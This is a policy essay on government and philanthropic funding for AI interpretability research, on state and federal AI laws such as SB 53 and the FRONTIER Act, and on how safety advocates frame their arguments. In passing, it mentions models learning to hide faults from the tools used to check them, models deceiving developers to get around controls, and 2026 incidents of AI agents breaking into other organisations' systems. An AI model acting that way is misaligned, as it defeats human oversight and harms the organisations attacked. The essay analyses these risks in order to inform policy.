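Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals in 2026 for detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for one to three years, along with computing, software engineers and credits for frontier models. Its separate programme on trustworthy AI offers up to $5 million per project. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested in Goodfire.

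In its interpretability pilot, Schmidt Sciences asks for tools that outperform methods without access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. This is a good condition, given how often simple prompting has matched the internal tools in auditing experiments. The philanthropy also wants negative results showing where ordinary training works better, which a company selling interpretability tools has little reason to publish. Its *AI Interpretability* describes a blinded competition in which one set of teams must uncover deceptive behaviours they do not know about in advance.

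Philanthropy therefore already funds work on detecting deception from a model's internals, which AI Forge's interpretability challenges do not specifically request. Governments could leave this work to donors, but the sums are modest and the Schmidt programme is a pilot. It may lead to a much larger investment if it goes well, or there may be no further funding.

The British government pools money with AI developers and other funders through its Alignment Project, which supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, a wider subject than interpretability. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the fund's total as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, lists Canadian and Australian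 public bodies, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the other backers.

Pooling addresses several of the problems in the two-developer example. Companies that will benefit and foreign governments whose citizens will benefit pay part of the cost. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money, though it might otherwise have spent the same amount on its own researchers. The arrangement also depends on sponsors continuing to pay. The February announcement promised a second round, but a later notice in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* states that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

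### A rule for spending public money

In *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), its response to the consultation on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, the think tank CNAS proposes criteria that could limit how much federal funding crowds out private investment. American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, and CNAS wants federal money to complement that investment. It would prioritize research that informs policy, helps agencies carry it out, lacks commercial incentives "for prioritization or publication", or supports foundational AI research.

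Publication matters because a developer may fund a method and keep it secret. If developer A in the second row does this, B never receives its 7. The government could then pay A to publish the method, which would be worthwhile at any price below 7, provided A would otherwise have kept it secret.

The criterion on foundational research is much looser and would admit most interpretability work, including projects that Anthropic and Google DeepMind already fund. An agency that relied on it alone could spend its whole budget on work in the second row. CNAS also names interpretability as a subject for federal funding, because a lack of it "hinders broad-based adoption in the public sector". But an agency could also ask for a more understandable model when it buys one, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends.

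### Access and independence

Companies have the models and computers for this research, while universities have more freedom to report what they find. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* argues that companies' incentives tend to favour "shiny products" whether or not the companies can explain them, while academics want to explain them but lack the hardware. It recommends the National AI Research Resource, an NSF-led pilot that gives researchers computing time.

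Public money can buy computing power. Amodei thinks academics could study many parts of interpretability without much computing power, and Cammarata's result came from a small, old model. But a government would have to negotiate with the developer, or make access a condition of a purchase, to see a commercial frontier model's activations.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2025) suggests a cheaper measure, requiring companies to adopt legal and technical protections for outsiders who test their models in good faith. It also asks the Justice Department to commit not to prosecute such researchers. These protections could help outsiders test a model, but would not give them access to its internals.

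Independence is probably a better reason for public funding than a shortage of money. Anthropic has published unflattering findings about Claude, but it chose which ones to publish. Goodfire is a separate company, but Anthropic is one of its investors and it needs model developers as customers. A university team on a public grant can publish a result that reflects badly on a developer without risking an investor or a customer, though it is less independent if it relies on that developer for access.

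Independence is harder to judge when governments and developers pay into the same fund. OpenAI said that its contribution would not influence which British projects receive grants, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That would rule out the most direct interference, but the fund's managers may still hesitate to embarrass a donor they hope will give again. Government money is not automatically neutral either, because an agency that has already bought a model may be as reluctant as its developer to hear that the model is faulty.

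### When understanding makes models more capable

Some people who worry about AI object to funding interpretability because understanding models can also help make them more powerful. Goodfire reports that it halved one language model's hallucinations, or confident false statements, by using interpretability in training. That makes the model more reliable, and also a better product that people will trust with harder work. If engineers learn how a model plans, they may be able to improve its planning for harmful tasks as well as useful ones.

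A government that prioritizes growth would count more capable models as a benefit, but to someone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly, those capabilities could cancel out the gain in safety. How much interpretability improves capabilities is uncertain. Goodfire's figure is the company's own and concerns one model, and a developer that only wanted a more capable system could spend its money on chips and data instead. Interpretability has probably added little to AI progress so far, but Goodfire's investors are betting that this will change.

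A narrower objection is that a model trained on a tool's readings may learn to hide faults from it, a risk Anthropic guarded against with Mythos Preview. Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* describes a dispute among safety researchers over whether the company's training work undermines interpretability as an independent check. Publishing a tool increases the risk of hidden faults, since any developer can then train against it. A public laboratory could publish its general method but keep its specific probes secret.

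The capabilities and crowding-out objections to public funding often apply to the same research, because developers will want to pay for methods that make models noticeably more capable. A government could largely avoid both problems by leaving product improvements to companies, although it cannot always tell in advance which discoveries will lead to them.

### The strongest and weakest cases

The case for public funding is strongest for independent tests of interpretability methods. Every buyer would gain from knowing how often a tool misses a fault or raises a false alarm, but the company that sells the tool could lose sales if the results are poor. Such tests are fairly cheap, because researchers can plant faults in open models without a developer's permission.

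The case for government funding is nearly as strong for tools that establish responsibility. A developer has little reason to pay for a method that might prove an accident was its fault. AI Forge's challenge on causal accountability fits this description, provided the method can work without the developer's cooperation. The case also applies to explanations for people whom AI systems judge. A lender chooses its own model, so the need of someone refused credit for an accurate reason creates little demand for such explanations unless the law requires them.

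Training researchers is another good use of public money. A company that spends three years teaching someone interpretability may lose her to a competitor, which then benefits from the training without paying for it. DARPA's chart of AI Forge lists a "talent pool" among what frontier companies receive.

The case for funding basic research on how large models work is less clear. Its results spread widely and may take years to become useful, but several companies already do this research and publish much of it. Grants are most likely to add something where academics pursue ideas that companies have dropped or check results that companies have announced.

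The case for government funding is weakest for reducing a commercial model's errors, designing explanations that customers like, and extracting discoveries from biological models that a drug company could patent. Tracing why agents fail after hundreds of steps partly belongs in this group. Developers will want to fix defects that their customers notice, so AI Forge would probably add more by funding records that outsiders can verify.

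A funder could partly check whether its grants pay for work that would have happened anyway by following the teams it narrowly rejects. Suppose that 12 of 20 such teams carry out their projects within a year using other money. If the funded projects were similar, only about eight in every 20 probably needed the grant. AI Forge's half-yearly calls should soon produce enough narrowly rejected teams to make this estimate.

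## Whether research funding takes the place of binding rules

Even if a government chose its interpretability projects well, it could do harm by treating the research as a reason not to regulate. People who connect research with regulation tend to hold one of three views.

Some regard research as a substitute for rules because, if a hospital can check a model itself, nobody needs to order the developer to do so. The White House comes closest to this view, since its Action Plan treats opacity as a problem for researchers and much AI regulation as red tape. But the White House does not seem to have argued that the research makes rules unnecessary.

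Others regard research as a precondition for binding rules, since lawmakers cannot sensibly require what nobody can measure. Amodei took this view when he opposed mandatory inspection of models' internals. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), applied similar reasoning to audits in December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports him saying that lawmakers first had to define what an AI audit would measure and which standards companies would have to meet.

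Critics see calls for research as a way to delay binding rules, because there is always more to find out. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell made this case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), comparing demands for more evidence about AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They want lawmakers to start with rules that generate evidence.

A lobbyist who asks for more research before a binding rule may be sincere or may be stalling. One way to tell is to ask her which result would be enough and whether she would then support the rule.

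### A veto and a later law

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. One of his objections was that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He asked a group of academics to help provide that analysis, and they published their report in June 2025. He signed a different bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

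Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the clearest American case of a politician citing missing research as a reason against an AI safety bill. It partly supports the precondition view, because the research ended and a binding law, SB 53, followed. But critics can point out that California lost a year and that SB 53 left out the shutdown and audit requirements. Newsom also had other objections to SB 1047, including that it singled out models by their size and cost. The research he wanted was about AI risks in general, and the veto came ten months before the Action Plan.

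### Research and deregulation in Washington

In the Action Plan, the White House told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) earlier investigations for theories of liability that unduly burden it. It also told agencies that fund AI to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend the money. The White House said AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The phrase "at this early stage" leaves room for rules later, but the White House did not name a research result that would end that stage.

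Some supporters of the interpretability actions also wanted to protect state laws. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed both the research and the Plan's statement that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. The AEI article called for a larger national effort on interpretability and warned against using federal money to override the states.

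The White House soon took a harder line on state laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He justified acting against state AI laws by arguing that 50 sets of rules are costly to follow, that some laws force ideological bias into models, and that some regulate business beyond the state's borders. He did not cite research as a reason. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. It also used federal money as leverage, by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a broadband programme.

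The order required the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. This instruction could affect interpretability more directly, because requiring disclosure is the least burdensome way for a state to get evidence about a model's internals from a company.

The White House followed the order in March 2026 with its National Policy Framework, a non-binding list of proposals for Congress. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that the framework would keep states out of three areas: AI development, uses of AI that would be lawful without AI, and developers' liability for other people's unlawful use of their models. The framework includes little about frontier risks. CSET infers that the administration would prefer that Congress bar states from acting in these areas and that Congress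 then not act either.

In September 2026 the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. It is a more plausible substitute for legislation than interpretability research, because it partly overlaps with the audit bills in Congress and a company could tell a legislator that it already has an auditor.

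### What opponents of state laws say

The plan includes both research funding and deregulation, but this does not show that the funding replaced binding rules. The White House might have opposed the same state laws without spending anything on interpretability. Better evidence would be a legislator or lobbyist citing the research as a reason to reject a bill, or agreeing to drop a requirement in exchange for a grant programme.

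The public statements mostly give reasons other than research funding. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The quoted part of the letter does not mention research. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. In Colorado, the pressure came from litigation. After lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, the state replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination in May with a weaker one based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

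Industry groups mainly object to the cost. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law because it risked a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

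CCIA's estimate shows a weakness in using the adoption rationale to argue for safety. Anyone who values interpretability because it speeds adoption gives opponents grounds to attack rules that slow it. If state laws slow adoption more than opacity does, a government that wants faster adoption should remove the laws first. An advocate who wants both the research and the rules needs another reason for the rules, such as preventing harm to people who never chose to use the system.

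Opponents of these laws have rarely needed to argue publicly that government-funded research is already addressing the problem, but they could be making that argument in private. A lobbyist might tell a senator that DARPA is already working on it, and the public record would not show the conversation.

### What the binding laws require

Three states have passed laws on frontier models since the Action Plan, so federal research funding has not stopped states from legislating. None of these laws requires a developer to study its model's internals.

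| Law | Start date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Similar duties, plus outside audits |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 | Make outputs interpretable to the organisation using the system; explain decisions to people affected |

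The American duties are weak evidence for the precondition view, because a company can meet nearly all of them without new science. For example, it can report that someone has stolen a model's weights without understanding the model's features. Better research would not make these duties redundant either. Even a perfect interpretability tool would not make the theft public, and a developer could keep the tool's findings secret unless a law or a customer made the developer publish them.

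The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 86 lets people who are significantly affected by a decision based on such a system ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is a requirement for explainability, and a lender could probably meet it by naming the factors that counted and describing how its staff used the score, without tracing how the network produced it.

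The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU delayed them through an amending law that took effect in July. The National Law Review reported that the new start dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed too. The separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot kept its August 2026 start date.

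The European Commission proposed the postponement partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were unfinished. In this case, the precondition argument helped delay a binding rule. But the unfinished work was mostly reaching agreement among standards bodies on documentation, testing and risk management, which a breakthrough in reading activations would not have sped up.

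### Research and rules in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put research, binding duties and limits on state laws into one discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes prizes for research on interpretability and explainability, and voluntary guidelines on interpretability from CAISI, which would get $100 million a year for three years. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed verifiers. For three years, the draft would also override state laws aimed at the development of AI models.

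If a team proved in 2027 that its tool could reliably detect deception, a state could not require developers to use it until the three years were up. That would be a real loss of rule-making power, but it would come from the clause overriding state law, not from the research money. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze. One of them, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told Keith's panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

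Congress has since dealt with research and rules separately. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that keeps the audits and incident reports but has no research programme. The House Science Committee meanwhile approved the AI Security and Innovation Act 29 to 0, after adding research on explainability and interpretability by voice vote. Obernolte withdrew an amendment that would have raised CAISI's authorised funding to $100 million.

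Several other bills that the committee approved that day set up voluntary programmes, for example to document AI models or report their flaws. The Science Committee handles research and standards, while the Energy and Commerce Committee handles most regulation of business, so one would expect research bills from the Science Committee. Its list of bills is therefore weak evidence that members vote for research to avoid binding rules, as a critic might conclude.

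The position changed again after Democrats won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She would also add audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by early December. Fiefia and Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

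### Buying only what someone can inspect

A government could connect research to duties on suppliers by favouring interpretable AI in its purchases, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends. For example, an agency could require a supplier of triage software to let an independent laboratory read the model's activations before the contract begins. This would not require a new law covering private customers, and it would give companies a reason to build models that outsiders can study.

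There is no agreed measure of how interpretable a model is, but the administration does not treat an imperfect measure as a bar to a purchasing condition. The Action Plan already tells agencies to contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", which is at least as hard to measure. A more serious problem is that few companies sell frontier models. If they all refused access, an agency would have to drop the condition or go without the models, and the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days, which leaves little time to bargain.

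### A duty that waits for a method

Lawmakers could also pass a duty now that takes effect once a method works. Suppose a laboratory prepares 100 models, plants a fault in 50 of them, and keeps the details secret. If a tool finds at least 40 of the faults and wrongly flags no more than 5 sound models, every large developer would have to start using it within a year. This answers the precondition argument, because developers would have no duty until someone had shown that it could be met. It also makes stalling harder, because the passing score is set in advance.

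A developer that publishes a tool good enough to pass the test creates a new legal duty for itself and its rivals, so it might publish less or let the tool narrowly fail. Public funding would help, because universities don't have this reason to hold back. The test results could also be misleading, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones and developers might train their models to beat the approved tool.

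The trigger might never occur. The European Commission first proposed a similar trigger for the AI Act, under which the high-risk duties would start some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates given above. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so companies knew when to be ready. American lawmakers could keep the trigger but add a final date, after which developers would have to use the best available method and publish its error rates.

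### A duty that grows with the science

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) takes a third approach. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier at once, whatever the state of the research. The verifier would choose its own methods but would have to plan to keep them up to date, and it would lose its licence if new technology made them obsolete. It could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

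Verifiers would then have a reason to pay for better interpretability tools, even without a grant. Unlike AI Forge's rules, the bill also specifies what happens after an unfavorable finding. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

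The precondition argument is strongest against the standard that verifiers would apply, which requires a developer to reduce catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and the only possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 per cent (20 ÷ 1,000). A verifier who can only place the chance somewhere between 0.5 and 5 per cent cannot tell whether it passes, and no current interpretability method comes close to narrowing that range. She would have to rely on judgement while being paid by a company that wants to release the model.

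The bill could also discourage developers from looking for deception in their models' internals. Developers would have to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company that monitors internals is more likely to discover such deception than one that reads only transcripts, so it would have more to report and get more bad publicity. Congress could reduce this effect by requiring every large developer to do some monitoring of internals, or by keeping early reports confidential, though buyers would then know less.

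## Whether safety advocates should argue from reliability and competitiveness

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Groups worried about dangerous AI had to choose which reasons to give an administration that wanted faster growth. Three of them argued that people would adopt AI more widely once it was reliable, but also wrote about its dangers.

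### What the three groups asked for

Among its 26 recommendations, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) asked for a stronger AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, for two reasons. For national security, the institute would track dangers such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons. For economic competitiveness, it would help America lead in reliability, since "Businesses will only fully embrace AI once it can reliably avoid major errors." ARI did not mention interpretability.

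In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy put "Build trust in American AI" first among its goals. It wanted research centres at the Department of Energy's laboratories to study explainability, secure design and resistance to attack. Much further down, it asked NIST for guidance on testing models for deception and scheming (pursuing hidden goals). It also suggested that a NIST "Center of Excellence" could replace the Safety Institute. The government dropped the word "safety" from the institute's name that June.

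*Securing American AI Leadership*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), matches the final Plan most closely. It proposed a national initiative on explainability, with DARPA leading the research, NIST developing standards and NSF funding universities. It also warned that a lack of explainability could hinder adoption, particularly in safety-critical sectors.

| Request | Who asked | What the Action Plan did |
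|---|---|---|
| DARPA-led research with NIST and NSF | FAS | Recommended a DARPA programme with CAISI and NSF |
| A place for AI security research in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan | IAPS | Gave priority to interpretability, control and robustness |
| A federal centre to evaluate models | ARI, IAPS, FAS | Gave CAISI many evaluation tasks |
| Explainability centres at Energy Department laboratories | IAPS | Gave the department a part in a hackathon |
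| Several years of dedicated funding | FAS | Named no amount |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | ARI | Included none |

The Plan mostly adopted the requests that named a subject or an agency, and left out those that would have committed money or given employees new rights. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the Federation of American Scientists welcomed the attention to interpretability but warned that the Plan would remain "aspirational" without funding, staff and timelines.

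### Why a match does not prove influence

Just Security reports that many other organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered the same consultation. The Institute for Progress (2025) came even closer to the Plan's reasoning. It argued that unreliability was holding back military use of AI, because current systems are opaque, behave unexpectedly in new settings and have weaknesses an enemy could exploit. These three faults roughly correspond to the Plan's three research subjects. The Institute also called for defence agencies to coordinate a large interpretability project.

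In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025), interpretability researchers Bau, McGrath and two colleagues made a different argument based on competition. They pointed out that OpenAI kept the internals of its reasoning models closed, so researchers were studying China's DeepSeek R1 instead. They proposed a standard that would let outsiders run experiments on a model's computations without being able to copy its parameters. They argued for it on competitive grounds, but it would also help safety researchers directly. The Plan's three interpretability actions do not include it.

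The adoption rationale was also several years old. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body, warned that leaders would not adopt unpredictable systems and Congress would not fund them. The Federation of American Scientists quotes this warning in its memo on interpretability and, like the Action Plan, asks for interpretability to be a priority in the R&D Strategic Plan. But the memo uses the name CAISI, which was introduced about seven weeks before the Action Plan, so it cannot have appeared earlier than that.

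Dean Ball, the Plan's main staff writer, published his own list of proposals soon after the November 2024 election. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he advised people entering government to have their policy ideas "pretty well baked" beforehand, because they would have no time to develop them there. The Plan may also have drawn on an earlier congressional report on AI. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) notes that many of that report's 89 recommendations align with the Plan.

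Early drafts of the Plan would be better evidence of influence, especially if a paragraph changed after officials read a particular submission.

### An alignment audience for AI Forge

In June 2026, an online post shared DARPA's call for AI Forge with people interested in AI alignment. It described the programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

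This hope differs slightly from DARPA's. DARPA wants agencies to use more AI, while the post's aim is for them to use the results of alignment research. If the Pentagon deployed a thousand new systems and checked none of them with the new methods, DARPA could still report faster adoption, but alignment researchers would have gained very little.

### The case for arguing from reliability

People who disagree about most AI policy support interpretability research. Public Knowledge's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* accuses the White House of giving technology companies "free rein", yet credits the Plan's support for research on interpretability and control. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, praised the Plan for handling risk through research, oversight and information sharing instead of sweeping regulation. ARI saw a bipartisan consensus emerging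 on many of the Plan's provisions.

The framing may not fully explain this support. A research grant places no duty on any company, so it might be popular whatever reason advocates gave. The Foundation's praise suggests that some supporters like the research partly because it is not regulation.

The framing could matter to an official like Ball. In September 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he thought the risk of a model "going rogue" was low, though not zero, so a submission that relied on that risk alone would probably not have persuaded him. But he also thought that many measures against catastrophic risks make ordinary products more reliable, according to a summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him. Officials who disagree about rogue AI can still support funding for a tool that finds hidden faults.

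The claim about adoption may also be true, which would give advocates good reason to make it. Ball's experience supports only part of it. He said the government's problem was getting AI into military operations at all. In that answer he blamed weak collaboration between AI companies and the military, and equipment from different makers that cannot exchange data, but did not mention opacity. He thought connecting all the equipment could take 15 to 20 years.

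ARI's claim is easier to defend than the Federation's because it concerns errors rather than explanations. A bank willing to use a system it can't explain still needs that system to work.

### Four objections

A sponsor who funds interpretability to speed up adoption can stop once AI is adopted without it. This could happen soon, since the Pentagon gave its workforce chatbots before AI Forge had made an award. One reply is that programmes often outlast their original justification, because they train researchers and give officials tools they want to keep. DARPA's XAI programme ended in 2021, but the Pentagon was still paying for the programme's toolkit in late 2024. A sponsor who was worried about catastrophe might also lose interest after a few years without a serious incident.

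Another objection is that a sponsor who wants adoption will judge the research by uptake, and so prefer lenient tests. Advocates can reduce this problem by asking for standard benchmarks and a public account of each technique's strengths and weaknesses, as the Federation of American Scientists did. These would make a lenient test easier to recognise, but only if the sponsor grants them along with the rest of the request.

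Officials may also feel deceived if they hear only about competitiveness and later learn that a group's main concern is loss of control over AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball warned in 2026 that anti-competitive moves "dressed up as safety" undermine the case for a coordinated slowdown. Presenting safety goals as competitiveness goals could do similar damage.

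The three groups have a good answer to this charge. ARI's submission warns about pandemics and cyberattacks on its second page. The Federation's memo lists scheming by misaligned systems among the reasons for interpretability research, and states that its author held an AI safety fellowship. After the Plan came out, two researchers wrote in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Researchers React* that it downplayed the danger of AI "operating outside of any human's control". They suggested that America and China might need to agree on shared guardrails, such as keeping to models that reason in human language.

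The last objection is that ordinary progress in AI can pass for progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of dozens of language models on general tests into one capability score per model, then checked how closely those scores tracked the models' results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was strong for many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as the result of safety research.

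Advocates who ask for "reliable AI" are especially vulnerable to this, because a more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes. Those gains are still worth having, since a patient benefits from a correct drug dose whatever produced it, but companies already have a commercial motive to pursue them. Ren and colleagues recommend safety metrics that researchers can separate from general capability. Audits with planted faults, such as *AuditBench*, can do this for interpretability by testing different tools on the same model.

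### Whether reframing persuades people

Climate campaigners have faced the same choice, because cutting emissions can also create jobs and improve health. *Promoting Pro-Environmental Action in Climate Change Deniers* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2012) found that people who doubted climate change were more willing to act when told that action would bring a more caring society or economic and technological progress than when told about climate risks.

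Bernauer and McGrath (2016) got a less encouraging result in *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy*. In two experiments with 1,675 people in total, they justified climate policy by its benefits for innovation and jobs, for communities or for health. None of these justifications clearly raised support more than the usual one about climate risk, and the researchers thought campaigners might as well keep using it.

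The studies measured different things in different participants, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that citing a side benefit may help most with people who reject the main reason. For arguments about rogue AI, that would include Ball, while an official already worried about rogue AI might need no reframing.

*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that showed news headlines to a total of 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Advocates who mention both kinds of risk may therefore draw less attention away from immediate harms than they fear. But the experiments measured public concern, not officials' willingness to fund research, and they did not test an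 argument from reliability or competitiveness.

An advocacy group could run that test itself by writing to all 535 members of Congress about interpretability funding. It could send the reliability argument to a random half and the risk argument to the rest, then count how many offices in each group agree to a meeting. If about 20 per cent of offices normally agree, a difference of less than about 7 percentage points could easily be chance, so the experiment could detect a large advantage for one argument but would probably miss a small one.

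### After the incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI paused some of its training and abandoned a planned release. Advocates could then cite real events instead of forecasts, but it is less clear whether officials became more willing to listen.

In 2024, 58 per cent of American adults were already more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, according to the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A later poll could show the effect of the incidents only if it repeated a question asked shortly before them, and even then other news might explain the change.

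Some statements by officials and former officials suggest a shift. The president signed the White House Accord about 14 months after his deregulatory Action Plan. Ball, now at OpenAI, has discussed an FTC letter that would reassure companies that a narrow agreement to slow down would not count as a cartel. Representative Trahan wants to extend the audits in the FRONTIER Act.

Each of these cases has another possible explanation. The president may have signed the Accord partly to prevent a law. Ball took catastrophic misuse seriously before the incidents and may not have changed his mind about rogue AI. Trahan began her rewrite after the November elections, and her bill already required audits.

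The Federation of American Scientists has also expanded its open work on AI risk. Its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes fellows who will help the government understand and manage AI risks. But the fellowship already used the words "AI safety" in 2025, so the Federation's willingness to speak directly is not new.

The incidents made the choice between the two arguments less important. An agent that attacks another company's computers is both a defective product and evidence that people can lose control of AI, so an advocate can cite it to officials who care about either problem. But such an attack is a better argument for research on AI control than for interpretability, because the agent has to be stopped first, whether or not anyone knows why it acted.

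### Leading with one reason and giving both

An advocate can open with reliability, because that is what the official she is addressing cares about, and still state her concerns about safety. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI*, on the R&D Strategic Plan, begins its summary with economic growth and scientific discovery, then warns that more autonomous systems "may become deceptive or even misaligned". The Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) similarly endorses the goal of American leadership before calling today's AI "fundamentally insecure and unreliable".

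Arguing from both reliability and risk could lose some support. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 officials would back interpretability funding on grounds of reliability alone, and that the risk argument would win over 15 of the rest. Mentioning risk would increase total support if it put off fewer than 15 of the first 50. Nobody has measured how many it would put off, and the number probably varies with the administration and the latest news.

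An advocate who argues for interpretability funding only from adoption may struggle to defend it later. Suppose the Pentagon decides in 2028 that its models are reliable enough and proposes to end the research. She would have to find a new reason, and officials might wonder why she had never mentioned it. If she had also argued from safety at the start, she could agree that the models work well and still ask whether anyone has checked them for deception.
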